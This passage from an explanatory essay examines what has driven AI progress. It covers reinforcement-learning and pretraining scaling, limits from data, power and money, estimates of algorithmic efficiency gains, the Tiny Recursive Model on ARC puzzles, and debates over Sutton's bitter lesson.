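Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured how the first of these pays off. They trained models on mathematics problems and recorded the pass rate on problems they had held back. A pass rate can't exceed 100%, so they fitted an S-shaped curve instead of a power law. With some of the letters changed to avoid a clash with Hoffmann's, it is

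*P*(*C*) = *P*₀ + (*P*ₘₐₓ − *P*₀) ÷ (1 + (*H*/*C*)^*k*)

Here *P*₀ is the pass rate at the start, *P*ₘₐₓ is its ceiling, *H* is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and *k* sets how steeply the pass rate climbs. For a model with 8 billion parameters, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour) closely predicted the results over the next 50,000.

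The ceiling depended on the training method. More precise arithmetic in the network's final layer raised it from 52% to 61%, and a larger model also raised it. For data, by contrast, Hestness and colleagues found that better designs gave a one-off gain but didn't change the slope. The forecasts also don't extend as far as those for pretraining. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that extrapolations up to twice the compute were very reliable in mathematics but less reliable for coding and planning.

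The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), used OpenAI's charts to compare the two new kinds of scaling, inference and reinforcement learning. On AIME, an American school mathematics competition, giving o1 100 times as much inference compute raised its score from about 20% to 80%. Giving it 100 times as much reinforcement learning only raised its score from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much training. The later results for o3 are roughly consistent with this, as 10,000 times as much training raised its score from 26% to 88%.

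One reason is that reinforcement learning supplies very little information. The model may generate thousands of tokens before it receives a single signal of whether the answer was right, whereas in pretraining it is corrected at every token. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining.

Scaling up reinforcement learning was still worthwhile at first, because companies used so little of it that even large increases added little to total training compute. If reinforcement learning grows from 1% of pretraining compute to 10%, the total rises by about 9%. Once the two are equal, the next tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from Elon Musk's company xAI suggested that its Grok 4 had reached this point in July 2025. Ord roughly estimates that a gain like the one from GPT-3 to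 GPT-4 would now take a million times as much reinforcement learning. To do that, xAI would have to replace every chip in its huge data centre with five more data centres of the same size, and use five years of the world's electricity.

The remaining cost is inference, which recurs every time the model answers. *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord from the research group Epoch AI, argues that this burden doesn't last, because the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls about five- to tenfold a year. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed 43 million tokens to score about 27% in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed 5 million to do the same that December, at roughly a third of the cost. Epoch AI also thinks the 10,000-fold figure rests on too few data points, and notes that the best method in Khatri's study climbed more than twice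 as steeply as a common alternative.

Ord's slopes seem to describe o1 and o3 fairly, but they come from one company and mostly from one exam, which is too little evidence to show that reinforcement learning is near its limit. Epoch AI's point about falling prices is sound, but it doesn't establish what the newest abilities cost when they first appear. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord asks that question about the longest tasks AI agents can do.

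Woodruff (2026), in *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting less affordable*, used data from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, to examine whether the improvements come from spending more on each task. METR estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. Even when Woodruff capped spending on each task at 1/32 of what a person would cost, this length doubled about every three months, so rising spending does not seem to explain the trend.

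### Did pretraining hit a wall?

In November 2024 Sutskever told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. A month later he said at the NeurIPS conference that pretraining as researchers knew it would end, because computing power was growing but there was only one internet to supply training data. Ord wrote in 2025 that pretraining had stalled. After that year's NeurIPS, Marcus wrote in *“Scale Is All You Need” is dead* that the field was finally starting to agree with him.

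Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's own figures for the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on code from its codebase that it had kept out of training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. Raschka (2026) drew the conclusion stated in the paper's title, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*.

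The critics were right that progress had slowed, though, and 0.022 a year is very little. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the forum commenter gw argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems, applied the research it had saved up and used computing power that was already available. If so, the flat stretch reflects OpenAI's trouble enlarging its models and is little evidence of what happens when a company succeeds. This seems the most likely explanation, but the graph plots loss against date rather than compute, so it can't separate the effect of bigger training runs from that of better algorithms.

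Models also kept improving during the flat stretch. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index, which combines many benchmarks, has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's data. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

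The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), thinks reinforcement learning may also explain a more recent acceleration at Anthropic. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, and Anthropic's did in late 2025. Both companies may have sped up because of the same one-off change, made at different times. If so, people who extrapolate from the combined frontier are counting that change twice.

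Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study with McCandlish and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, has published a falling loss curve for Anthropic's models too. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he recommends using loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but warns that it leaves out what reinforcement learning adds. Nobody knows how much further the loss can fall. This unknown floor is Hoffmann's *E* for a different set of text, and Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list it among the weaknesses that Pachocki himself acknowledged.

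By late 2026, AI models had produced results that fit badly with claims that progress had stalled. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists a proof that solutions to the equations of fluid flow can blow up in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid, and a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture on quantum computers. AI agents also translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks and found nearly a thousand security holes in the core of the Linux operating system.

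Sutskever's 2024 claim about a plateau therefore looks wrong as a general statement, even if it described OpenAI well at the time. His later view, that another hundredfold increase would not transform what models can do, is harder to judge because companies have changed their algorithms, reinforcement learning and use of inference at the same time. Nobody has published a run that scales up pretraining a hundredfold while keeping the rest the same.

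### Data, power and money

Hoffmann's formula shows why data could become a limit. With the published constants, an infinitely large model trained on Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens would still have a loss of 1.85. Ten times Chinchilla's compute would give almost the same loss, 1.86, if the data grew along with the model. At 20 tokens per parameter, 10,000 times Chinchilla's compute would require 140 trillion tokens.

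Genewein and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, think developers may get past a shortage of good text fairly smoothly by training models on data the models generate themselves, in simulations and in the real world. This is easiest where a computer can check the results, as in mathematics and programming. It is much less clear how well it works for history or law.

The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year for a decade. At that pace, a tenfold increase takes 20 months, and Ord's millionfold increase would take ten years. Global AI computing capacity is growing nearly as fast, doubling every seven months, according to an Epoch AI finding listed in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*.

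Larger training runs also need more power. If the energy efficiency of chips grows 1.5-fold a year, about as fast as compute per dollar, then a fourfold annual increase in compute requires 2.7 times as much power each year, unless companies train for longer. A run that draws 100 megawatts now would need over 13 gigawatts in five years, about the output of 13 large nuclear reactors.

Money may be the tighter limit, because most of the growth in compute comes from spending. Genewein and colleagues estimate that a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much compute each year, and that investment in hardware has grown about 2.5 times a year. Another decade of such investment growth would multiply annual spending by about 9,500, which no economy could support. They think the current pace might continue until at least the end of this decade, but consider it just as possible that present methods will reach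 their natural limits by then. If investment stopped growing, a tenfold increase in compute would take nearly six years instead of 20 months.

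## How much of the progress came from better algorithms?

If spending on computers stopped growing, better algorithms would have to supply more of the progress. Researchers measure *algorithmic progress* by how much less training compute is needed to reach a fixed level of performance. For example, if a model needed 1,000 units of compute to reach a certain score in 2020, and better methods had cut this to 100 by 2023, the algorithms would have become ten times as efficient.

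*Effective compute* is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If algorithms have become 10 times as efficient since 2020 and a company has 100 times as much physical compute, its effective compute has grown 1,000-fold. With the 2020 methods, it would need 1,000 times its 2020 physical compute to do as well. Because the two factors multiply, researchers often divide the credit by counting factors of ten, which in this example gives two to compute and one to algorithms.

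The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts growth in training compute for the largest models at about fivefold a year and improvement in algorithmic efficiency at roughly two- to sixfold a year. Together, these rates would increase effective compute 10- to 30-fold a year, with algorithms supplying 30% to 53% of the growth. Some estimates fall outside even this wide range.

### The eight-month estimate

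Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, made the best-known estimate. They gathered results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, all tested on how well they predicted either Wikipedia articles or an older collection of texts called Penn Treebank. They then adapted Hoffmann's formula for the loss, so that each parameter and each training token counts for more as the years pass:

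*L* = *A*/(*N* × e^(*gt*))^*a* + *B*/(*D* × e^(*ht*))^*b*

Here *t* is the number of years since a starting date, and *g* and *h* are the rates at which algorithms get better at using parameters and data, respectively. If *g* is 0.5, a model trained one year later performs as if it had 65% more parameters. Compute is proportional to *N* × *D*, so effective compute grows at the rate *g* + *h* even if physical compute stays the same. Ho and colleagues omitted *E*, the loss that no amount of scaling removes, because their data were too noisy to estimate it. They tried about 90 versions of the formula and checked how well each one predicted the performance of models excluded from the fit.

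Ho and colleagues' preferred estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is a 2.7-fold efficiency gain per year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. At that rate, efficiency would have improved about 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023. Physical compute grew about a millionfold over the same period, which accounts for 58% of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale. When Ho and colleagues instead divided up the improvement in the models' predictions, compute accounted for 60–95% of it.

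Nobody has observed a gain of 22,000, or even 10,000, between two models in the data. The formula also assumes that every lab has equally good methods at any given time, which is false. Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could bias the result badly, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. Anson Ho, the paper's first author, later called this argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026).

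### What the transformer changed

Ho and colleagues also estimated that the transformer by itself cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7.

Before 2017 most language models were *recurrent networks*. A recurrent network reads a text one token at a time and keeps what it has read in a *state*, a list of numbers of fixed length. At each step it combines the old state *s* with the new token *x*:

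*s*ₜ = *F*(*s*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ)

The most successful kind of recurrent network, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), adds gates that learn which parts of the state to keep and which to overwrite. But step 1,000 cannot start until step 999 has finished, so a chip that could do thousands of calculations at once sits idle much of the time. The state also has to hold everything that might matter later, however long the text is. If a name appears once, on the first page of a novel, the state has to preserve it through tens of thousands of updates.

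A transformer keeps separate information about every earlier token and doesn't have to squeeze the text into one state. For each position, attention gives the earlier tokens weights *w* according to their relevance, and adds up their stored information *v* in those proportions:

*o*ₜ = *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₜ*v*ₜ

During training, the whole text is available from the start, so the computer can work on all positions at once. But the number of comparisons between tokens grows with the square of the text's length. A text of 1,000 tokens needs about 500,000 comparisons, and one of 10,000 tokens needs about 50 million.

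### Gains that grow with scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) investigates which ideas produced the 22,000-fold gain. The researchers took a small modern transformer, replaced its components with older ones and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the newer components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, all the tested improvements since the LSTM reduced it 7.9-fold, although multiplying their separate gains gives 21.7-fold. Even with generous allowances for untested innovations, the total gain stayed under 100-fold.

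They then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. The transformer's loss fell faster as compute grew, so its advantage rose from 7.9-fold at an easy loss target to 29-fold at a harder one.

A single new design can look like a long series of inventions if its loss falls faster with compute than the old design's. Suppose the part of the loss that scaling can remove falls as *C*^−0.07 for an old network and *C*^−0.10 for a new one. To match the old network's loss, the new one needs less compute by a factor that grows as *C*^0.3, where *C* is the old network's budget. That factor doubles with every tenfold increase in *C*. A company that adopted the new design and then spent ten years only buying computers would still appear to make steady algorithmic progress.

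Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to a typical large budget for 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to transformers gives a 352-fold gain, Chinchilla's better balance between model size and data gives 3.7-fold, and everything else gives 2.6-fold. Multiplied together, these give a total gain of about 3,360-fold. The first two, which depend on scale, account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement Moore's law would provide in ten years.

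The measured rate of progress can even be zero, depending on the comparison. A *mixture-of-experts* transformer uses only some of its parameters on each token, which roughly halves the compute it needs compared with an ordinary transformer. If a company trains larger and larger mixture-of-experts models, their advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two.

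The figure of 352 is shaky. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and Ho complained of "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". Researchers have also spent years learning to tune transformers, while few have tried to scale up LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. But when Gundlach and colleagues made the difference in slope 25% larger or smaller, the two big changes still accounted for most of the gain. Their explanation seems more believable than the idea that inventions arrived at a constant rate for ten years.

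### State-space models and hybrids

A *state-space model* goes back to a fixed-length state but updates it by a much simpler rule:

*s*ₜ = *A*ₜ*s*ₜ₋₁ + *B*ₜ*x*ₜ

Because each update only multiplies and adds, a computer can combine many steps in parallel during training, which it can't do with an LSTM. In Mamba, a version that Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, *A* and *B* also depend on the current token, so the model can learn what to remember and what to drop. Producing the next token takes the same amount of work however long the text is, while in a transformer the work grows with the length of the text.

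Models that compress their input into a fixed-size state are still limited by memory. A state that can store a million bits can't reproduce a random string of two million bits, whereas a transformer can refer back to the string itself.

In 2024 Roger Waleffe and colleagues at Nvidia compared transformers with state-space models by training models with 8 billion parameters on the same data, up to 3.5 trillion tokens. The pure state-space models matched or beat the transformer on many standard tests, but did worse at copying from the prompt, such as finding a person's number in a phone book. A hybrid with attention in about 7% of its layers beat the transformer on all 12 standard tests, by 2.65 points on average, and the team predicted that it could generate text up to eight times as fast.

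Hybrids seem to get much of the benefit of attention from a small amount of it, and they cost less to run. But a comparison at a single large size gives little evidence of how their advantage changes with scale. If it stays the same as models grow, it is a useful saving. The transformer mattered so much because its advantage over the LSTM seems to have kept growing.

### Better data, and newer estimates

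Much of what researchers call algorithmic progress may be better data. Dwarkesh Patel and Han tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026). They took a public model recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on combinations of the two. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest data gave a 12-fold gain over the oldest, while the newest recipe gave a 3.7-fold gain.

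Multiplying the two separate gains gives 44-fold, but changing both together gave only 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Gundlach and colleagues saw the same kind of overlap between their improvements. The tests were also fairly easy, and most were multiple-choice. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering helps small models most, because big models have room for mediocre text as well.

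Hans Gundlach found slower progress when the data was held fixed. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026), he analysed a public competition to train a small language model to a set loss as fast as possible. Efficiency had improved about 1.6-fold a year since GPT-2 in 2019, and he found little sign that the gains depended on scale. He thinks some of the gains that seem to come from better data come from better use of it, since OpenAI trained GPT-2 on the same text many times over.

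Two other estimates use different evidence. *The Price of Progress* (2025) used the price of running open models, removed the effect of cheaper hardware, and estimated algorithmic progress at about threefold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) suggested a much higher rate. It tracked how fast the least training compute needed by any existing model to reach a given level of ability fell over time.

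| Estimate | Gain per year | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6-fold | Small models, data held fixed |
| Dwarkesh Podcast | 1.6-fold | Small models, data and recipes together |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | Small experiments extended to 2023 budgets |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.7-fold | Published models, 2012–2023 |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3-fold | Cost of running open models |
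| Epoch AI | 10-fold | Anson Ho's best guess, including training after pretraining |
| MIRI | 60-fold | Catching up with abilities that already exist |

Ho thinks there is an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50, but says his guess might be somewhat arbitrary.

Catching up takes less compute than leading, partly because of *distillation*, which means training a small model on a bigger one's outputs. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of the compute. Researchers usually count only the small model's compute, not the compute used to train the bigger one. Distillation can't be the whole explanation, because some of the studies with high estimates tried to exclude distilled models.

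In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Compute explained 80–90% of performance at the frontier, where the best models' training compute had grown nearly 5,000-fold. Improvements shared across the industry had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute. Methods mattered much more below the frontier. The compute that major developers needed to reach a fixed low score fell 50-fold, and two models from the same company could differ more than 40-fold in compute efficiency.

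Their figure for the frontier probably overstates the contribution of compute. Almost every model in the sample is a transformer, so the results can't show the gain from adopting the transformer, which is the largest known algorithmic gain. Their regression also assumes that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, which Gundlach's experiments contradict. The best model in their data was GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI then trained its successor, GPT-5, with less compute, by doing more reinforcement learning and similar training on a smaller model. The same page describes reasoning models as an improvement as big as the transformer, at least on some benchmarks.

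### The Tiny Recursive Model

Some of the most striking evidence that progress can come from ideas rather than compute is the Tiny Recursive Model, a network with only 7 million parameters. GPT-3 had 25,000 times as many. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau described the model in *Less is More* (2025), which won the top paper award in a contest that Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) review in *ARC Prize 2025*.

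The contest uses ARC puzzles, which Chollet designed to test learning instead of knowledge. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. One rule might be to fill every closed shape with red. Every puzzle has a different rule, and none requires language or facts about the world.

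The model works with three things: the question *x*, its current answer *y*, and a scratchpad *z* of numbers that people can't read. It starts with a poor answer and improves it in two stages:

1. Update the scratchpad several times, using *z* ← *f*(*x*, *y*, *z*).
2. Update the answer once, using *y* ← *f*(*y*, *z*).

The model repeats this cycle up to 16 times, using the same tiny network *f* for every step, which gives it the effect of a very deep network without the extra parameters. Training requires a better answer at each improvement step, so the model learns to correct its own mistakes.

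The network, which would fit easily on a phone, scored 45% on the original puzzles, ARC-AGI-1, and 8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The 8% is remarkable for a network that small, though Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% on ARC-AGI-2 at the end of 2025, at a cost of $0.81 a puzzle.

The Tiny Recursive Model's method may not transfer well to other work. The model has no pretraining and learns from ARC puzzles alone, including the example pairs from the puzzles used to test it, so its parameters contain nothing about medicine or French. ARC suits such a model because Chollet designed the puzzles not to require that kind of knowledge. The model also needs exact answers to train on, which tasks such as writing a marketing plan don't have. Its drop from 45% on ARC-AGI-1 to 8% on ARC-AGI-2 suggests limits even within ARC. Jolicoeur-Martineau also found that adding layers made the results worse, because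 the larger network overfitted the small set of puzzles. Language models, by contrast, improve when developers enlarge the model and its data together.

The result shows that a good idea can save an enormous amount of compute on one kind of problem, but nobody has shown the same saving across the range of tasks that any definition of AGI requires.

### Google DeepMind's two accounts

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

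On 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Here the phrase means AI systems helping researchers design, train and debug the next ones.

The two accounts are compatible. If new ideas are getting harder to find, a lab may need a lot of help from AI just to keep improving at its old pace. The October account is better evidence on whether progress had sped up, because it is based on measurements rather than an executive's remark in an interview. AI helpers also need compute to run, so their contribution can't be credited to ideas alone.

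*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models what would happen if AI kept improving AI while the number of chips and human researchers stayed fixed. In the model, progress accelerates without limit only if AI takes over research tasks fast enough and each doubling of total research effort more than doubles the amount of AI research a chip can do. The paper's best estimate is that each doubling of effort produces 1.07 doublings in research per chip, barely above the threshold of 1, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Runaway progress occurred in 49% of the simulations. It occurred in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency gains and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest, so the result depends heavily on the figures in the table above. The model leaves out any shortage of compute for experiments or training, and either shortage would make runaway progress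 less likely.

### Is "compute or ideas" a sensible question?

The definition of effective compute assumes that better algorithms can replace compute, so making algorithms ten times better counts the same as using ten times the compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that this formula is wrong for AI so far, because algorithmic progress has mostly favoured large scales. In the extreme case it considers, better algorithms help only while there is enough training compute to use them.

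In a simple version of that case, capability equals the smaller of two numbers, one for algorithms and one for compute. If algorithms are at 100 and compute is at 10, even a perfect new algorithm adds nothing, and if the numbers are reversed, more chips add nothing. The question of what share of the result came from each therefore has no answer. The real history is less extreme, since the transformer saved compute even in very small models, but it is closer to this case than the usual percentages suggest.

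Finding better algorithms also takes compute. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale and then disappoint at large scale. Rejecting an idea that would work at large scale is a harder mistake to notice. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an idea might make small models worse and large ones better, so a lab with few chips would discard it. Training GPT-2 to reason at length, for example, would probably have been a waste of time.

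Efficiency figures also don't capture one of the main contributions of new ideas, which is to make larger training runs possible. Patel and Han argue that much research on model design served this purpose by stopping large runs from becoming unstable or running out of memory. An invention that lets a company use 100,000 chips instead of 1,000 may save no compute on a small run, and most accounts would attribute the resulting improvement to compute.

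A company can match last year's best model mainly with better methods and data. Building a new leading model has usually also taken much more compute, though GPT-5 was an exception. If compute stopped growing, algorithmic progress would probably slow too, but the estimates in the table can't be used to predict by how much, because they all come from years when compute was growing quickly.

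## Do large language models follow the bitter lesson?

Sutton says that large language models follow the bitter lesson only in part. Engineers train them with a general method and an enormous amount of computation, as he recommended in 2019. But he told Patel in September 2025 that the models are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". They improve as they are trained on more text, which researchers find satisfying, just as they once enjoyed adding rules to chess programs. Sutton expects the supply of text to run out and systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

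### What Sutton thinks is missing

Sutton also objects to imitation itself. In pretraining, a good answer to a passenger who asks how to reach Leeds by noon is whatever a person would probably have written, even if following it wouldn't get the passenger there on time. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that brings reward, so a system can check its beliefs against what happens. He argues that without such a check, a model has no goal and its answers can't count as right or wrong.

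Patel suggested that predicting the next token is a goal. Sutton replied that it can't be, because predicting the tokens doesn't change them. He also denied that large language models predict the world. A model can guess what a user will say next, but if the user says something else, its parameters stay the same.

Predicting what people say overlaps with predicting what happens in the world more than Sutton allows. Text records the consequences of many actions, such as those in chess games, repair logs and laboratory results, and a model needs some grasp of them to predict what comes next. But a model that learns only from text can't choose an action and observe the result. Someone who only read diaries might notice that people who carry umbrellas often get rained on, but they would have to leave the umbrella at home a few times to test whether carrying it causes rain.

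Sutton also complains that the models stop learning once they are in use. He thinks the world is far more complex than any mind in it, partly because it contains so many other minds, so nobody can teach a system everything in advance. A new employee, for example, has to find out what a particular client likes and how the office works. AI assistants get some of the benefit of this kind of learning by keeping notes about their users and reading them later. Sutton's business partner Khurram Javed told Sequoia Capital that the coding tool Cursor is an exception, because it updates the weights of its autocomplete model from what users do. But Cursor pools data from many users instead of letting each one train a personal copy, because updating a network on one example at a time tends to damage what it has already learned.

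In the same conversation, Sutton called language models "an amazing scientific breakthrough" and put skilled use of language at "20 percent or a quarter of intelligence". He didn't explain how he would measure that, so the figure is best read as an opinion. He also now has a commercial interest in the answer. Constantin (2026) reports in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* that he left John Carmack's company Keen in July 2026 to start Oak Lab, which aims to build an AI that learns in real time.

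### Learning from a cake

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Sutton, his former supervisor, describe the alternative to imitating people. They argue that imitation can make a system competent at many things but probably not superhuman at most of them, because the data doesn't yet contain new theorems and inventions.

In one of their examples, a model learns to write cake recipes. Training on thousands of human recipes teaches it what recipe writers usually put after "bake for". If an expert then grades the model's own recipes, it also learns what the expert expects to taste good. For the model to learn from consequences, somebody has to bake the cake, eat it and report back, and that report becomes the reward. The model might then discover a strange combination that works but that the expert would have marked down after only reading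 the recipe.

People still set the goals in this scheme. A user might ask to get fitter, and a neural network would turn the request into a reward calculated from heart rate, sleep and steps. If the user is unhappy with the results, their feedback adjusts the reward, so a little human input can guide a lot of learning.

Silver and Sutton's best evidence comes from mathematics. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more using a program that checks proofs. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the competition's hardest, according to *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*. Together with a separate geometry program, it earned a silver-medal score.

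A computer can check a proof quickly and cheaply, but baking 100 million cakes would be slow and expensive. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that physical experience takes time, and suggest that lengthy drug trials could slow AI's improvement of itself. So an agent in the physical world has to learn a great deal from each attempt. Sutton told Patel that it would learn from everything it observes, with the reward as a small part. That is plausible, since animals seem to do it, but he hasn't yet shown it working at scale.

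Sutton was also less critical of language models in the paper than he was five months later. He and Silver wrote that current technology, with the right algorithms, was already a strong enough foundation, and they cited DeepSeek's reasoning model as a sign that the change had begun. According to Jin (2026), in *A Conversation with Sutton, the Father of Reinforcement Learning*, published in Chinese, Sutton told reporters in July 2026 that he was somewhat disappointed that the field had concentrated on human data for eight years, but that agents were bringing it back to experience. Most of those agents are language models.

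### Whose knowledge counts?

Rogers takes the point about human knowledge further than Sutton does. Her ICLR Blogposts piece distinguishes two readings of the bitter lesson. The "soft" reading is that methods relying on human knowledge lose to methods relying on computation, and the "hard" reading is that scale is all you need. She doubts that many language researchers believe the hard reading. She also argues that language models don't fit the soft reading, because scaling them has made researchers more dependent on what people write.

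Rogers's main evidence is the way developers choose training data. In a *data ablation*, a team trains models on different mixtures of text and keeps the mixture that produces the best scores on chosen benchmarks. If extra pages of school mathematics raise the arithmetic score, the team adds more of them. Rogers compares this to symbolic AI, in which engineers wrote hundreds of patterns by hand, whereas now they collect hundreds of examples of each pattern. Patel and Han's experiments fit her account, since newer data reduced the compute their small models needed by more than newer designs did.

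She thinks this method has a built-in limit. A few patterns in language are very common, and a huge number are rare. Almost any large sample covers the common ones but misses many of the rare ones, and nobody knows which.

Rogers also cites the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, on which OpenAI reported results after getting exclusive access to the data. The benchmark's creators had not disclosed that access. To Rogers, this suggests that even a company with OpenAI's talent saw task-specific human knowledge as the best way to raise its score. Her suspicion about OpenAI's incentives is reasonable, but the episode is weak evidence about what improved the model, because she doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the problems. She notes that Gemini 3 reportedly did better without special access.

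The usual reply is that learning from text differs from hand-coding knowledge. The machine-learning blog pytholic reads Sutton as objecting only to knowledge that researchers build into a system's structure. On this reading, researchers may still use what they know to choose the data, rewards and tests.

The train problem shows why the distinction matters. A programmer who writes that an hour has 60 minutes has to know the rule, and that line of code will never do anything else. A team that adds a million timetables doesn't need to know any rules, and the same training procedure will learn French if the text is French. A bigger network also learns more from the same timetables, whereas a faster computer doesn't make the line of code more capable. Language models therefore improve with more computation, which is the property Sutton cares about most. The reply doesn't solve the supply problem,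 though, because people still have to write good new text even as chips get cheaper every year.

Developers hope to get around this with *synthetic data*, which a computer generates. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that using it is "a big mistake", because any program that generates data describes a much smaller world than the real one. Javed added that people have to decide which synthetic data is good. For example, to train a drone that flies by echolocation like a bat, engineers would first have to work out what the data should look like. The interviewer pointed out that some companies train self-driving cars mostly in simulation, and Javed replied that teams of engineers had to keep correcting the simulators. He would rather have agents learn their own simulators and correct them from experience.

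Rogers makes a narrower objection in her ICLR slides. She accepts that synthetic text can teach a model the form of a summary, but says the facts in the summary have to come from people.

Both objections are much stronger for history than for mathematics. AlphaProof's 100 million proofs were computer-generated too, and it learned things from them that weren't in the human ones. They were useful because a checker outside the model could reject mistakes. A model can't use that kind of checker to find out what the rent laws are in Leeds or what the French call an umbrella. People invented these laws and words, so a system has to learn them from people. Rogers's argument is strongest for this kind of knowledge, and it applies to Sutton's agents as well. Javed agrees that those agents should learn from human culture as part of their experience.

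### Is imitation a bad place to start?

Patel accepts much of Sutton's criticism but thinks imitation is a good starting point. In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, he borrows Sutskever's comparison of human text to fossil fuels, which are limited in supply but were a necessary step between water wheels and solar panels. He also argues that imitation and reinforcement learning are much the same process, because predicting a token is like playing a very short game with a reward for a good guess.

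The mathematics mostly supports him. Let *p* be the probability that a model gives the correct next token. Pretraining adjusts the parameters to raise log *p*. Suppose that the model instead picked a token according to its own probabilities and received a reward of 1 for a match. Its average reward would be *p*, and if ∇ stands for the direction and strength of the best adjustment to the parameters,

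∇*p* = *p* × ∇log *p*

Pretraining and learning from rewards push the model's parameters in the same direction. But when the model gives the correct next word a probability *p* of one in a thousand, the push from rewards is on average a thousand times weaker, because the model rarely guesses right. The two methods differ more over many steps. In pretraining, the next word comes from the text regardless of what the model guessed, whereas an agent's mistakes affect the situations it faces next. Patel leaves out this difference when he equates the two methods, and it is the one Sutton cares about.

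The weak push also explains why reinforcement learning needs a reasonable starting point. A network that chose at random among 50,000 tokens would produce a particular five-token answer about once in 3 × 10²³ attempts, so it would practically never get a reward to learn from. After pretraining, it might succeed once in 20 attempts. AlphaGo Zero could start from random moves because every game of Go has a winner, however badly both sides play. Most tasks don't guarantee a success to learn from, and even AlphaProof started from a pretrained language model.

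OpenMined's *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson* agrees with Sutton that babies and animals don't learn by copying text, but points out that they inherit the results of evolution. A machine that started with nothing would have to redo much of what evolution did.

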